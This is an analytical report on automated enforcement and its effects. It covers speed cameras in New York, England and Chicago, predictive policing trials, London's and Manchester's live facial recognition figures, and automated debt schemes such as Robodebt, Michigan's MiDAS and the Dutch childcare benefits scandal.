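New York added cameras and extended their hours in a few large steps. Growth was slower in England and Wales, where the data also show what happens to offences that cameras cannot detect. The figures come from the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) and exclude London's Metropolitan Police, which records its cases differently. The Home Office publishes the changes since 2011 mainly as percentages, so most of the 2011 column is estimated from them.

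| | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded motoring offences | about 2.1 million | 2,934,790 |
| Speeding | about 1.4 million | 2,536,194 |
| Other offences | 663,528 | 398,596 |
| Ended in a retraining course | about 0.3 million | 1,501,618 |
| Ended in a fixed penalty notice | about 1.6 million | 1,074,062 |
| Ended in court action | about 0.2 million | 359,110 |

Recorded offences rose by 40 percent while traffic grew by 11 percent. Cameras detected 98 percent of the speeding offences in 2024. Offences other than speeding, many of which still need an officer at the roadside, fell by 40 percent. It seems more likely that police now record what their equipment can detect and miss more of the rest, though drivers may have become more careful about everything except their speed. Cheap detection can therefore shift enforcement from some offences to others as well as increase it.

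The penalties became milder over the same period. A driver can take a retraining course instead of being prosecuted, at most once in three years for the same offence. The course takes a few hours and costs a fee, but adds no points to the licence. The share of cases that ended in a course rose from 14 percent in 2011 to 46 percent in 2014, as more forces joined the national scheme, and reached 51 percent in 2024. The number of cases that ended in a fine or in court fell by about a fifth, although police recorded far more offences.

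Court cases, by contrast, rose by 63 percent, and the courts could not always keep up. Police cancelled 490,272 cases in 2024, 60 percent more than in 2019. Some forces blamed a lack of court time, because a case lapses if it does not reach court within six months. The Metropolitan Police recorded 3.6 times as many speeding offences as in 2019, perhaps partly because London had lowered its speed limits, and cancelled 37 percent of all its cases.

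### Chicago's lower threshold

In March 2021, Chicago lowered the threshold for speed camera tickets from 10 miles per hour over the limit to 6, with a $35 fine for drivers up to 10 over and $100 for faster ones. This multiplied the city's tickets without requiring more cameras, because far more drivers go slightly too fast than much too fast. In 2022 the elected city council voted down a proposal to restore the old threshold.

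The number of tickets has since fallen. *Chicago speed cameras take $90.9 million from drivers in 2024*, from Illinois Policy, an advocacy group critical of the cameras, counts 1,320,507 tickets with a fine in 2024, which is 241,906 (15 percent) fewer than in 2023. Revenue has been falling since the threshold changed. This looks like New York's pattern of a jump followed by a partial decline.

Stacey Sutton and Nebiyou Tilahun of the University of Illinois Chicago studied Chicago's speed cameras in 2022, using data from before the change. They estimated that the cameras had cut fatal and severe injury crashes by about 15 percent, but found little relationship between how many tickets a camera issued and how much safer it made the road. A camera may issue few tickets because it deters speeding very well, or thousands because the road is so wide that people speed regardless. Even Illinois Policy,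 which suspects the city of wanting the revenue, reports that crashes near the cameras fell by 2 percent between 2012 and 2022 while they rose by 27 percent across the city.

### Cameras for other offences

When drivers slow down, a government can use its cameras to enforce other rules. In fiscal 2025 New York issued about 700,000 fewer speed camera tickets than the year before. But parking and camera tickets together rose by about 455,000, to 16.5 million, according to New York City's finance department, so other kinds of ticket must have increased by more than a million. Part of that increase came from cameras on buses, which used to catch only vehicles in bus lanes but now also catch those blocking bus stops or double parked along the route. Tickets from the bus cameras rose by 551 percent in a year. In November 2023 the city also began to weigh trucks automatically on part of the Brooklyn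 Queens Expressway, where the fine for an overweight truck is $650, according to the city.

England is testing cameras like Queensland's. A 2026 trial in the West Midlands used them to look for unfastened seatbelts and drivers holding phones. Its counts are of potential offences and can't be treated as counts of fines, because most of the images that Queensland's software flags never lead to a fine. Later counts are also likely to be lower than the first if drivers respond as they did to New York's speed cameras.

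### Who pays

A camera cannot see who is driving, which removes one source of bias that affects roadside stops. NYC DOT also found no link between a neighborhood's share of residents of color and its number of cameras. Car owners in New York tend to be richer than other residents. In the Bronx, 19 percent of households with incomes of $25,000 or less own a car, compared with 79 percent of those with incomes above $200,000.

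ProPublica analyzed millions of Chicago camera tickets from 2015 to 2019 and found that households in mostly Black and mostly Hispanic ZIP codes received them at about twice the rate of households in white areas. ProPublica pointed to road design, since many of the busiest cameras stand on wide streets that encourage speeding. The cameras applied the same rule to every driver, but the burden was unequal because the city had built its streets unequally across neighborhoods.

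A flat fine is also harder on poorer people, and New York adds $25 if the owner does not pay within 30 days, so people who are short of money may end up paying more for the same offence. Moran and NYC DOT have both suggested escalating fines for repeat offenders. These would put more pressure on the few drivers who keep offending, but they would also add to the debts of people who already can't pay.

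### Sanctions and total burden

New York issued about 72 times as many speeding tickets in 2023 as in 2013, the last year before the cameras. Police wrote 83,202 tickets in 2013. The cameras did not replace police tickets at first. Police tickets rose to 152,381 in 2018, then fell, dropping 39 percent after 2019 to around 85,000 a year. Cameras added 5.9 million tickets in 2023. Camera tickets have fallen since, but in 2025 they still outnumbered police speeding tickets by nearly 65 to one.

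The total burden rose much less because the camera fine is small. How much less depends on the average cost of a police ticket, which is between $178 and $688 with the surcharge.

| | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, if every police ticket cost the minimum | $15 million | $312 million |
| Fines, if every police ticket cost the maximum | $57 million | $355 million |

The burden in fines grew between six-fold and 21-fold, while the number of sanctions grew 72-fold. The fine figures are face values, and many of the worst offenders never pay. They also leave out licence points and insurance costs, which only police tickets bring and which changed little between the two years. If the legislature had set the same minimum fine for camera tickets as for police tickets, camera tickets would have cost drivers more than $1 billion in 2023 instead of about $300 million.

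In England and Wales, it is unclear whether the total burden on drivers has risen since 2011. More people now receive some kind of sanction and more go to court, but fewer receive a fine. The answer depends on how a few hours in a speed awareness course compare with a fine and three points on the licence, and drivers offered the choice mostly seem to prefer the course.

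## Whether predictive policing and facial recognition lead to more arrests

An arrest requires police officers, unlike a speed camera ticket. Software that makes suspects easier to find could lead to more arrests by saving officers time. It could also change very little if officers already have more people to arrest than they can get to.

Predictive policing forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Researchers tested it in several American cities in the 2010s. Live facial recognition picks wanted people out of a crowd, and London's police have used it often enough for a rough estimate of how much police work each arrest takes.

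### How the forecasts work

The best-known system, PredPol, borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes. Burglars often come back to the same street, so a burglary raises the risk nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into squares 150 metres wide and calculate the expected crime rate in each one:

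λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run average and each tᵢ is the time of a past crime there. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. The day after a burglary, the forecast is about 0.038, nearly double the average. A month later it is almost back to average. The software ranks the squares and prints the top 20 on a map for officers to patrol.

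This method, called place-based prediction, uses no information about individuals, while person-based prediction scores them. In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a Strategic Subject List of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model rated them highly mainly because police had arrested them alongside people who were later murdered. Local commanders received the names and decided what to do.

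Predictive policing and facial recognition software only makes suggestions. A forecast costs almost nothing to produce, but it has no effect until an officer drives to the area it flags or knocks on a door.

### What the trials found

All the main evaluations tested software from the 2010s, which is simple by current standards.

| Place | What researchers compared | Crime | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
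| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | Days with the software's map and days with an analyst's map | Lower when officers spent more time in the software's squares | Lower or unchanged |
| Kent, England, 2013 | Accuracy of the two kinds of map, without patrols | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shreveport, Louisiana, 2012 | Three districts with forecasts and three with maps of recent crime | No significant difference | Not tested |
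| Philadelphia, 2015 | Districts with different kinds of patrol in the forecast areas | Lower with marked cars, but not significantly | Not tested |
| Chicago, 2013 | People on the list and similar people who were not | No change in shootings or murders | More arrests for shootings |

In Los Angeles, a crime analyst and the software each marked the map squares where burglaries and car crime seemed most likely. Each day, officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing there were two kinds. Over 510 days, the software's squares contained 4.2 percent of these crimes and the analysts' squares 2.2 percent. The software also did better in Kent, where nobody patrolled the squares. In the Maidstone area, it predicted 9.8 percent of crimes and the analyst 6.8 percent.

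The software's greater accuracy matters only if the patrols it directs prevent crime. Mohler and colleagues estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the software's squares prevented about one crime. At the usual level of patrol, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division each week, a 7.4 percent reduction. The estimate for patrols in the analysts' squares was less than half as large and not statistically significant. However, the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error, so the trial does not establish that the software was better at preventing crime. Mohler and colleagues calculated the 7.4 percent relative to having no patrols in the squares, although CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes it as an improvement over the analysts.

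Officers also chose how long to spend in the squares, depending on how many calls they had to answer. They would have had less time to spare on days with many crimes, so some of the link between more patrol and less crime could come from crime reducing patrol time. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol and three more sat on its board of advisers, so they had a stake in the result.

Predictive policing software saved a Los Angeles analyst up to two hours of work a day. Officers spent about ten hours a day patrolling the squares in each division, whether the software or an analyst had drawn the map, so people still did nearly all the work.

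Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found that in the same trial, total arrests in each division fell or stayed the same on days when officers used the software's map. Officers made more arrests inside the squares the software chose, but those squares also had more crime. The share of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between days with the software's map and days with the analysts' map. This is some evidence that the software was no more biased than the analysts, though both maps could have sent officers to minority neighbourhoods too often.

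Mohler and colleagues think the patrols worked by deterring would-be burglars, which would fit with fewer arrests. Durlauf and Nagin make a similar argument about visible police in general.

### Officers, overtime and air conditioning

The Shreveport trial best illustrates what happens when forecasts are cheap but officers are expensive. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) evaluated it for RAND, an American research organisation. In some districts, police used a statistical model to find blocks with at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the coming month, and paid officers overtime to work there. Three other districts used the same kind of overtime in places where crimes had recently clustered.

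Over seven months, crime fell no more in the districts with forecasts than in the others. With only six districts, the trial could have missed a modest effect. But the forecasts added little to what the police already knew, because the risky blocks were mostly the same from month to month.

The two commands that received the maps used them differently. In one, officers stopped people for small violations, such as walking in the road where there was a pavement, and checked their names against police databases. They arrested people who had warrants or serious records and let the others go with a polite warning. In the first four months, property crime in this command fell by 35 percent compared with its control districts. But monthly overtime hours fell by more than 60 percent over the trial, and the gains disappeared. The other command struggled to find volunteers for the work, partly because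 other overtime was more appealing and few of the available cars had air conditioning.

Officers in the three districts worked about 5,200 hours and filled in 786 cards recording people they had stopped, or one for every six or seven hours. Nobody had collected these cards systematically before, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecasts led to more stops. The number of cards fell along with the hours worked, from 274 cards in July to 33 in December, even though the forecasts continued.

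In Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned police districts to respond to crime forecasts by sending a marked car, sending an unmarked car, telling officers about the forecasts, or not responding at all. Only the marked cars seemed to help. Property crime in the forecast areas was about 31 percent lower during the marked-car patrols and 40 percent lower in the eight hours afterwards. However, the number of crimes was very small, and neither reduction was statistically significant. The areas were also so small that even a real effect of this size would hardly have changed crime across a district.

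Chicago's list is the exception. In a 2016 study by the RAND team behind the Shreveport evaluation, people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting than similar people who were not on it, but no more or less likely to be shot or killed. The researchers suspected that some officers had used the list to find suspects in shootings, although the city had presented it as a way to prevent violence. Commanders had no clear instructions about what to do with the names, and their officers already knew how to make arrests.

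### When patrols create the data

Critics of predictive policing worry about a feedback loop, in which police record more crime where they patrol more, and the software then sends them back to those places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that this can happen even when officers honestly record what they see. In one example, a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in neighbourhood A and an 11 percent chance in neighbourhood B. A sensible police force would send about 52 percent of its patrols to B, but the force in the model ends up sending all of them there.

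As a simplified example, suppose the force makes 1,000 patrols a year. It divides them equally in the first year, and then each year in proportion to the crimes its officers found the year before.

| Year | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 105 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 107 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 109 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 110 |

People in B eventually face almost twice as many patrols as at the start, and offenders in A can expect to get away with nearly every crime. But the number of crimes police find rises by less than 5 percent, because the force has no more officers than before. In this model, a feedback loop changes who gets arrested much more than it changes the number of arrests.

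The loop depends on crimes that police discover for themselves, such as drug offences. Victims usually report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby. If the force in the example gave equal weight to crimes that residents reported, it would send about 54 percent of its patrols to B under Ensign and colleagues' formula, which is close to the right share. This assumes that people in both neighbourhoods are equally willing to call the police, which is often untrue.

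Police data can differ greatly from actual behaviour, as drug records from Oakland, California, show. Ensign and colleagues compared the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents, 609, with another that had 7. Estimates from national health surveys suggested that drug use was only about 1.6 times as common in the first. Their simulation, which started from the police records, eventually sent every patrol to the first neighbourhood, although the survey estimates would have justified sending only 61 percent. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already found the same kind of runaway effect in 2016, when they simulated PredPol on Oakland's drug data.

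The Los Angeles trial is the main evidence on the other side. Its software forecast burglary and car crime, most of which victims report. In the division where researchers checked, the software's squares contained 4.7 percent of crimes on days when officers patrolled from the analyst's map instead, and 3.9 percent on days when officers patrolled the software's squares. A feedback loop should have made the second figure higher, although a gap this small could be chance.

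The software did keep choosing the same places much more than the analysts did. After 30 days, 62 percent of its squares were still on the map, compared with 3 percent of an analyst's. Its better accuracy suggests many of these places really had more crime, but their residents would have seen a lot more of the police.

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction that would cost a police force almost nothing. If 90 percent of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there but still count those that residents report. In their simulations, this brought patrols back into line with underlying crime rates.

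### What became of the tools

Most of the systems in these trials are no longer in use. Chicago retired its list in 2019. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023. But a competitor, SoundThinking, still sells software that plans patrols from crime forecasts, and the British government announced in 2025 that it wanted, by 2030, an AI-based map of where crime is likely to happen.

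Some police departments adopted predictive policing software on weak evidence. Atlanta extended PredPol to the whole city without a randomised test, after crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in two pilot zones. *What Works in American Policing*, a review by the think tank R Street Institute, concludes that "the more rigorous the test, the more modest the findings".

Journalists obtained more than 7 million PredPol forecasts for 2018 to 2021 and examined 38 American cities and counties, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. They found that the software had more often marked poorer neighbourhoods and those with more Black and Latino residents. But in the places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in marked areas were about the same on days with and without a forecast. Many officers probably ignored the forecasts.

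Person-based lists could do more harm with few officers, because the officers concentrated on a few hundred names. The same article describes a Florida sheriff's list on which at least one in ten people were minors. Many of these children had only one or two previous arrests, but deputies checked on them thousands of times. A count of arrests would leave out nearly all of these checks.

### Facial recognition in London

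Live facial recognition points officers to a particular person a few metres away, which is more useful than a forecast. On the day of a deployment, or the day before, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) draws up a watchlist that includes people wanted by the police or the courts and people who must obey court conditions, such as registered sex offenders. The list for a street market in Walthamstow had 16,000 names, according to the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*. Cameras on a van scan everyone who walks past, and software scores how closely each face resembles the photographs on the list. If the score is 0.64 or more, the system sends the camera image and the watchlist photograph to the officers' phones. They then approach the person and decide what to do. If there is no match, the system deletes the data immediately.

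Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police deployed live facial recognition 203 times and scanned about 3.1 million faces. The system produced 2,077 alerts (Police Professional, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). Ten of the alerts were false, and officers made 962 arrests (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025).

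From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested a cheaper form of live facial recognition in Croydon, south London, using remotely monitored cameras fixed to lampposts at either end of the high street. This freed its vans for use elsewhere. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, 173 arrests and one false alert. The table below compares these results with Greater Manchester Police's, which come from adding up the entries in that force's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments*.

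| | London, Sept 2024 – Sept 2025 | Croydon pilot | Greater Manchester, Oct 2025 – July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 24 | 56 |
| Faces scanned | about 3.1 million | about 470,000 | about 678,000 |
| Arrests | 962 | 173 | 76 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | 3,200 | 2,700 | 8,900 |
| Arrests per deployment | 4.7 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Deployment time per arrest | not published | 35 minutes | about 3 hours 10 minutes |

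Facial recognition took more than five times as long to produce an arrest in Manchester as in Croydon. This may be partly because the Met chose Croydon as a crime hotspot where earlier deployments had gone well, while Manchester's police also scanned crowds at a marathon, a football ground and the Brit Awards. Officers arrested none of the nearly 60,000 people who passed the cameras at the marathon.

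The Met also reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same months a year earlier. It did not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras, so the fall could have other causes.

### Officer time per arrest

The amount of police time each arrest takes is harder to establish. In reply to a freedom of information request in 2024, the Metropolitan Police refused to disclose how many officers it sends to a deployment and said it held no figures on costs. If ten officers worked on each Croydon operation, an arrest took about six hours of police time on average, and if twenty did, it took nearly twelve. Neither figure includes custody and paperwork. Officers in Alexandria spend about seven minutes reviewing each speed camera violation.

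Finding a wanted person without facial recognition may well take longer, since it can involve several visits to old addresses. The Met says its cameras save this time but has not published a comparison.

One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras in Croydon ran for about 100 hours in six months, or roughly 2 percent of the time. They could have run day and night, but the Met switches them on only when officers are there to respond. Although scanning another thousand faces costs almost nothing, an alert can lead to an arrest only if an officer acts on it.

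Facing a budget shortfall of £260 million and the loss of 1,400 officers, the Met nevertheless announced in August 2025 that it would double its deployments of live facial recognition (South East Londoner, *Live facial recognition*). Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said that policing would fail if it could not "keep pace with criminals through technology" (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The force plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The first on Oxford Street are due in December (Crow's Nest, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026).

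The Met's facial recognition arrests have so far risen with deployments. The BBC's figures imply about 580 in 2024, and South East Londoner reports 1,010 in 2025. The Met makes on the order of 100,000 arrests a year, so the 2025 figure is about 1 percent of the total. If the technology replaces only some of the work of officers who have left, total arrests could fall even while facial recognition arrests rise.

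### New coercion or old warrants

Most of the 962 people arrested were already wanted, 549 by the courts and 347 by the Met, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Another 85 fell into a third group. The three groups add up to 981, so some people probably belong to more than one. For those who were wanted, a judge or detective had already decided that the police should arrest them, and the cameras made it cheaper to carry out that decision. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years.

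The people arrested are worse off than if the police had never found them, and some would otherwise have stayed free for years. Someone who defines coercion by legal rules could still say that nothing has changed, because the law already required these arrests. The enforcement gap for warrants has narrowed, just as it did for speeding when New York installed cameras. Whether this is welcome depends on what the warrants are for. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation, and few people would want those suspects to stay free because looking for them was expensive.

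If the cameras were only helping police arrest a backlog of wanted people, arrests should eventually fall, as speeding tickets did, until they matched the rate at which courts and detectives issue new warrants. There is no sign of this yet in London as a whole. The Met scanned about 3,200 faces per arrest in the year to September 2025 and about 3,500 in the calendar year 2025.

With people under court conditions, however, the cameras can uncover offences that nobody knew about. In Lewisham, officers stopped a registered sex offender and found a private browsing application on his device, which his court order did not allow. He received a 20-month sentence. In another case, officers found a convicted sex offender with a six-year-old girl whose mother did not know about his past. Breaches of conditions accounted for 37 of the 173 arrests in Croydon. As in Hawaii's HOPE programme, cheap monitoring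 lets officials check conditions that they otherwise rarely check. With cameras, they might do so whenever the person goes shopping.

Many of these checks find nothing wrong. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. Across the year, about 1,100 of the Met's alerts were correct but did not end in an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against facial recognition, complained that most of the people the technology flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is true, but the police put people with court conditions on the list in order to check on them.

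Manchester's police watchlist grew from about 3,000 names to more than 9,000 in December 2025, which offers a small test of what a longer list does. The cameras scanned a similar number of people per deployment before and after the change. Alerts rose from 3.1 to 5.2 per deployment, but arrests stayed at about 1.4. The share of alerts with an "other" outcome, meaning some action besides arrest, rose from 16 percent to 52 percent. The register does not explain who joined the list or what these outcomes were, and the locations varied. The most likely explanation is that the new names were mostly people the police wanted to check rather than arrest. Scanning for the longer list cost the force almost nothing, and it led police to stop more people but not to make more arrests.

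### False alerts

Ten false alerts in 3.1 million scans is a very low rate. The Met says that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. It also says that it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. A false alert can still lead to an unpleasant stop. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the system misidentified in February 2024, says that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest although he had shown them several identity documents. He and Big Brother Watch took the Met to court.

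Eight of the ten people were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that this was a "very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, which the cameras do not record. About 14 percent of Londoners are Black. If 30 percent of the people scanned were Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 600 times. The share would have to be around half for the result not to be significant by the usual standard. The Met may have used a different test, but a small sample can still be strong evidence when the imbalance is this large.

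The makeup of the watchlist and the choice of locations could also cause the imbalance. A false alert happens when a passer-by resembles someone on the watchlist, so if many people on the list are Black, Black passers-by will trigger more false alerts even if the software works equally well on every face. Big Brother Watch's Jake Hurfurt argues that ethnic minorities are overrepresented on the watchlist. The Met attributes imbalances among its alerts to the places it chooses, which are crime hotspots and often poorer areas. According to South East Londoner, nearly half of the deployments in 2025 were in wards where the Black share of the population was above the London average.

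A higher matching threshold would reduce false alerts whatever their cause, but it would also miss more wanted people. At its current settings, the Met could expect about 100 false alerts a year if it scanned ten times as many faces, and about 80 of them would involve Black people if the current proportion held.

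## What happened when governments automated debts and penalties

Police need officers to arrest the people whom facial recognition picks out, but a government can collect a debt without sending anyone. It sends a demand, and if the person doesn't pay, it takes the money from a benefit, a wage or a tax refund. In the 2010s, Australia and the US state of Michigan used software to flag suspicious benefit records, determine that people owed money and add penalties. Both systems used simple rules and arithmetic that any current AI system could handle.

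### How Robodebt worked

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The welfare department had long compared the earnings people declared with what their employers told the tax office, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases by contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for pay records. This account comes from the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

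The scheme that became known as Robodebt began with pilots in 2015. It kept the comparison but dropped most of the investigation. The department wrote to people about the mismatch and told them to explain it online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights of the employment period, a method called income averaging. Employers often gave the period as the whole year, even for someone who had worked only part of it.

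Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each benefit fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme's 10 percent penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although the student owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a student in a similar position and reports that about 53 percent of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods.

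The student now had to prove the software wrong, sometimes about work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department's letters left out the compliance team's phone number to push people online. Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the pilots, so officials could have expected most of the debts to be based on averaging. By January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system had averaged debts, a total of 99,404 people, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

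The department had been reviewing 20,000 files a year, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. By the time the government stopped raising debts this way in November 2019, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

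The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts in 2020, and a 2021 settlement added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. That averages roughly A$3,800 each before deductions. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

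### Cheap notices, a savings target and weak appeals

Lower costs explain the scale of Robodebt. The first budget proposal covered 866,857 mismatches in the records, which would have taken officers about 43 years to work through at their old pace. Comparing the records was already cheap, and the new savings came mostly from skipping the checks that followed and leaving recipients to do much of that work. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

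A savings target helps explain why officials went ahead with a method their own lawyers doubted. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible, had said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In 2014 lawyers in his department had warned that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

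A weak appeals process allowed the scheme to run for four years. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging income could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases without appealing the rulings and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on the method.

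The scheme lost money despite its savings target. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that it had cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million. The 2026 settlement, which may cost up to A$548.5 million including legal and administrative costs, could bring the net loss to about A$1.1 billion.

### Michigan's fraud findings

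Michigan's system, MiDAS, accused people of fraud, which is more serious than owing money. It replaced older unemployment benefits software in October 2013. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, MiDAS spread a person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did over fortnights. If the result conflicted with what the person had declared, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to their online account. Anyone who did not answer within ten days, or who chose certain answers, was found to have committed fraud. They then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 bill.

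Because MiDAS looked back over six years, many of the accounts belonged to people who had long since found work and stopped checking them. They had 30 days to appeal after the finding, and some learned of it only when the state took their tax refund. The complaint cites a state audit that found the agency left more than 90 percent of phone calls about appeals unanswered.

An early review of about 22,000 Michigan unemployment cases concluded that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported a fuller review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

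| Fraud findings, October 2013 – August 2015 | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, about 70 percent of these findings were wrong, and nobody had appealed any of them. Appeals had settled only 4,955 other cases, about 7 percent of the total, so almost all the mistakes would have stood if the agency had relied on people to contest them. Investigators seem to have reduced errors, though they may have received the clearer cases, and their 44 percent error rate was still very high.

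Most of the people MiDAS had wrongly flagged for fraud had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't meant to cheat. The review that cleared them led to $20.8 million in refunds.

Michigan had no published savings target like Australia's, but the state gained financially. The account that receives unemployment penalties and interest took in $26.7 million in the year before MiDAS and $61.0 million in fiscal 2016 (Gielczyk, 2019, *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*). Legislators began spending the money on job training, and in fiscal 2018 they used $14.5 million of it in place of ordinary tax revenue. Income had been rising before MiDAS, and nobody knows how much came from false accusations. The state had also tightened eligibility rules two years before the system started. Steve Gray, a later director of the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless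 people receiving benefits was "baked into the system".

The courts took years to provide a remedy. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit over unfair procedure proceed (Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019)). Four years later the same court ruled for the two agency supervisors still being sued, partly because the four remaining plaintiffs had been sent notices and could have appealed before losing any money (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). In a separate case, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could receive compensation (Michigan Public (2022)), and a $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). The state also agreed to a $55 million settlement over collecting repayments before resolving people's appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's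 *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024)). Michigan now forbids fraud findings that rest only on a mismatch found by a computer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores and made the decisions. Having a nationality other than Dutch raised the score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials were not told why the model had selected a family.

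The penalty caused the worst harm. When parents made a small mistake, such as not paying part of their own contribution, the authority demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

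Lower costs mattered less here than in Australia, since officials still handled the cases. According to Amnesty, the recovered money was supposed to cover the cost of the extra checks, so there was a financial target. Parents could appeal, but they usually lost because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A state can therefore ruin thousands of families without automating the decision, if the rule is harsh and judges uphold it.

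### Why wrong accusations can pay

If 5 percent of an agency's debt notices are wrong, sending 20,000 notices a year wrongly accuses 1,000 people. At the same error rate, sending 20,000 a week wrongly accuses 52,000 people a year. The error rate is also likely to rise, because officers who can check only a few files choose the most suspicious ones, and a larger programme has to include weaker cases. Automated mistakes also tend to affect everyone in the same way, which makes them more damaging but easier to correct all at once, as the Australian government did when it cancelled the averaged debts.

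The number of people who pay money they don't owe also depends on how hard it is to dispute a notice. In a hypothetical example, an agency sends unchecked notices to 1,000 people, only 200 of whom owe money, and everyone who disputes a wrong notice wins. If disputing is hard, half of the other 800 pay anyway, which is 400 people, compared with 40 people, or 5 percent, if disputing is easy.

| | Officers check first | No checks, hard to dispute | No checks, easy to dispute |
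|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from people who owe | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Collected from people who owe nothing | $0 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
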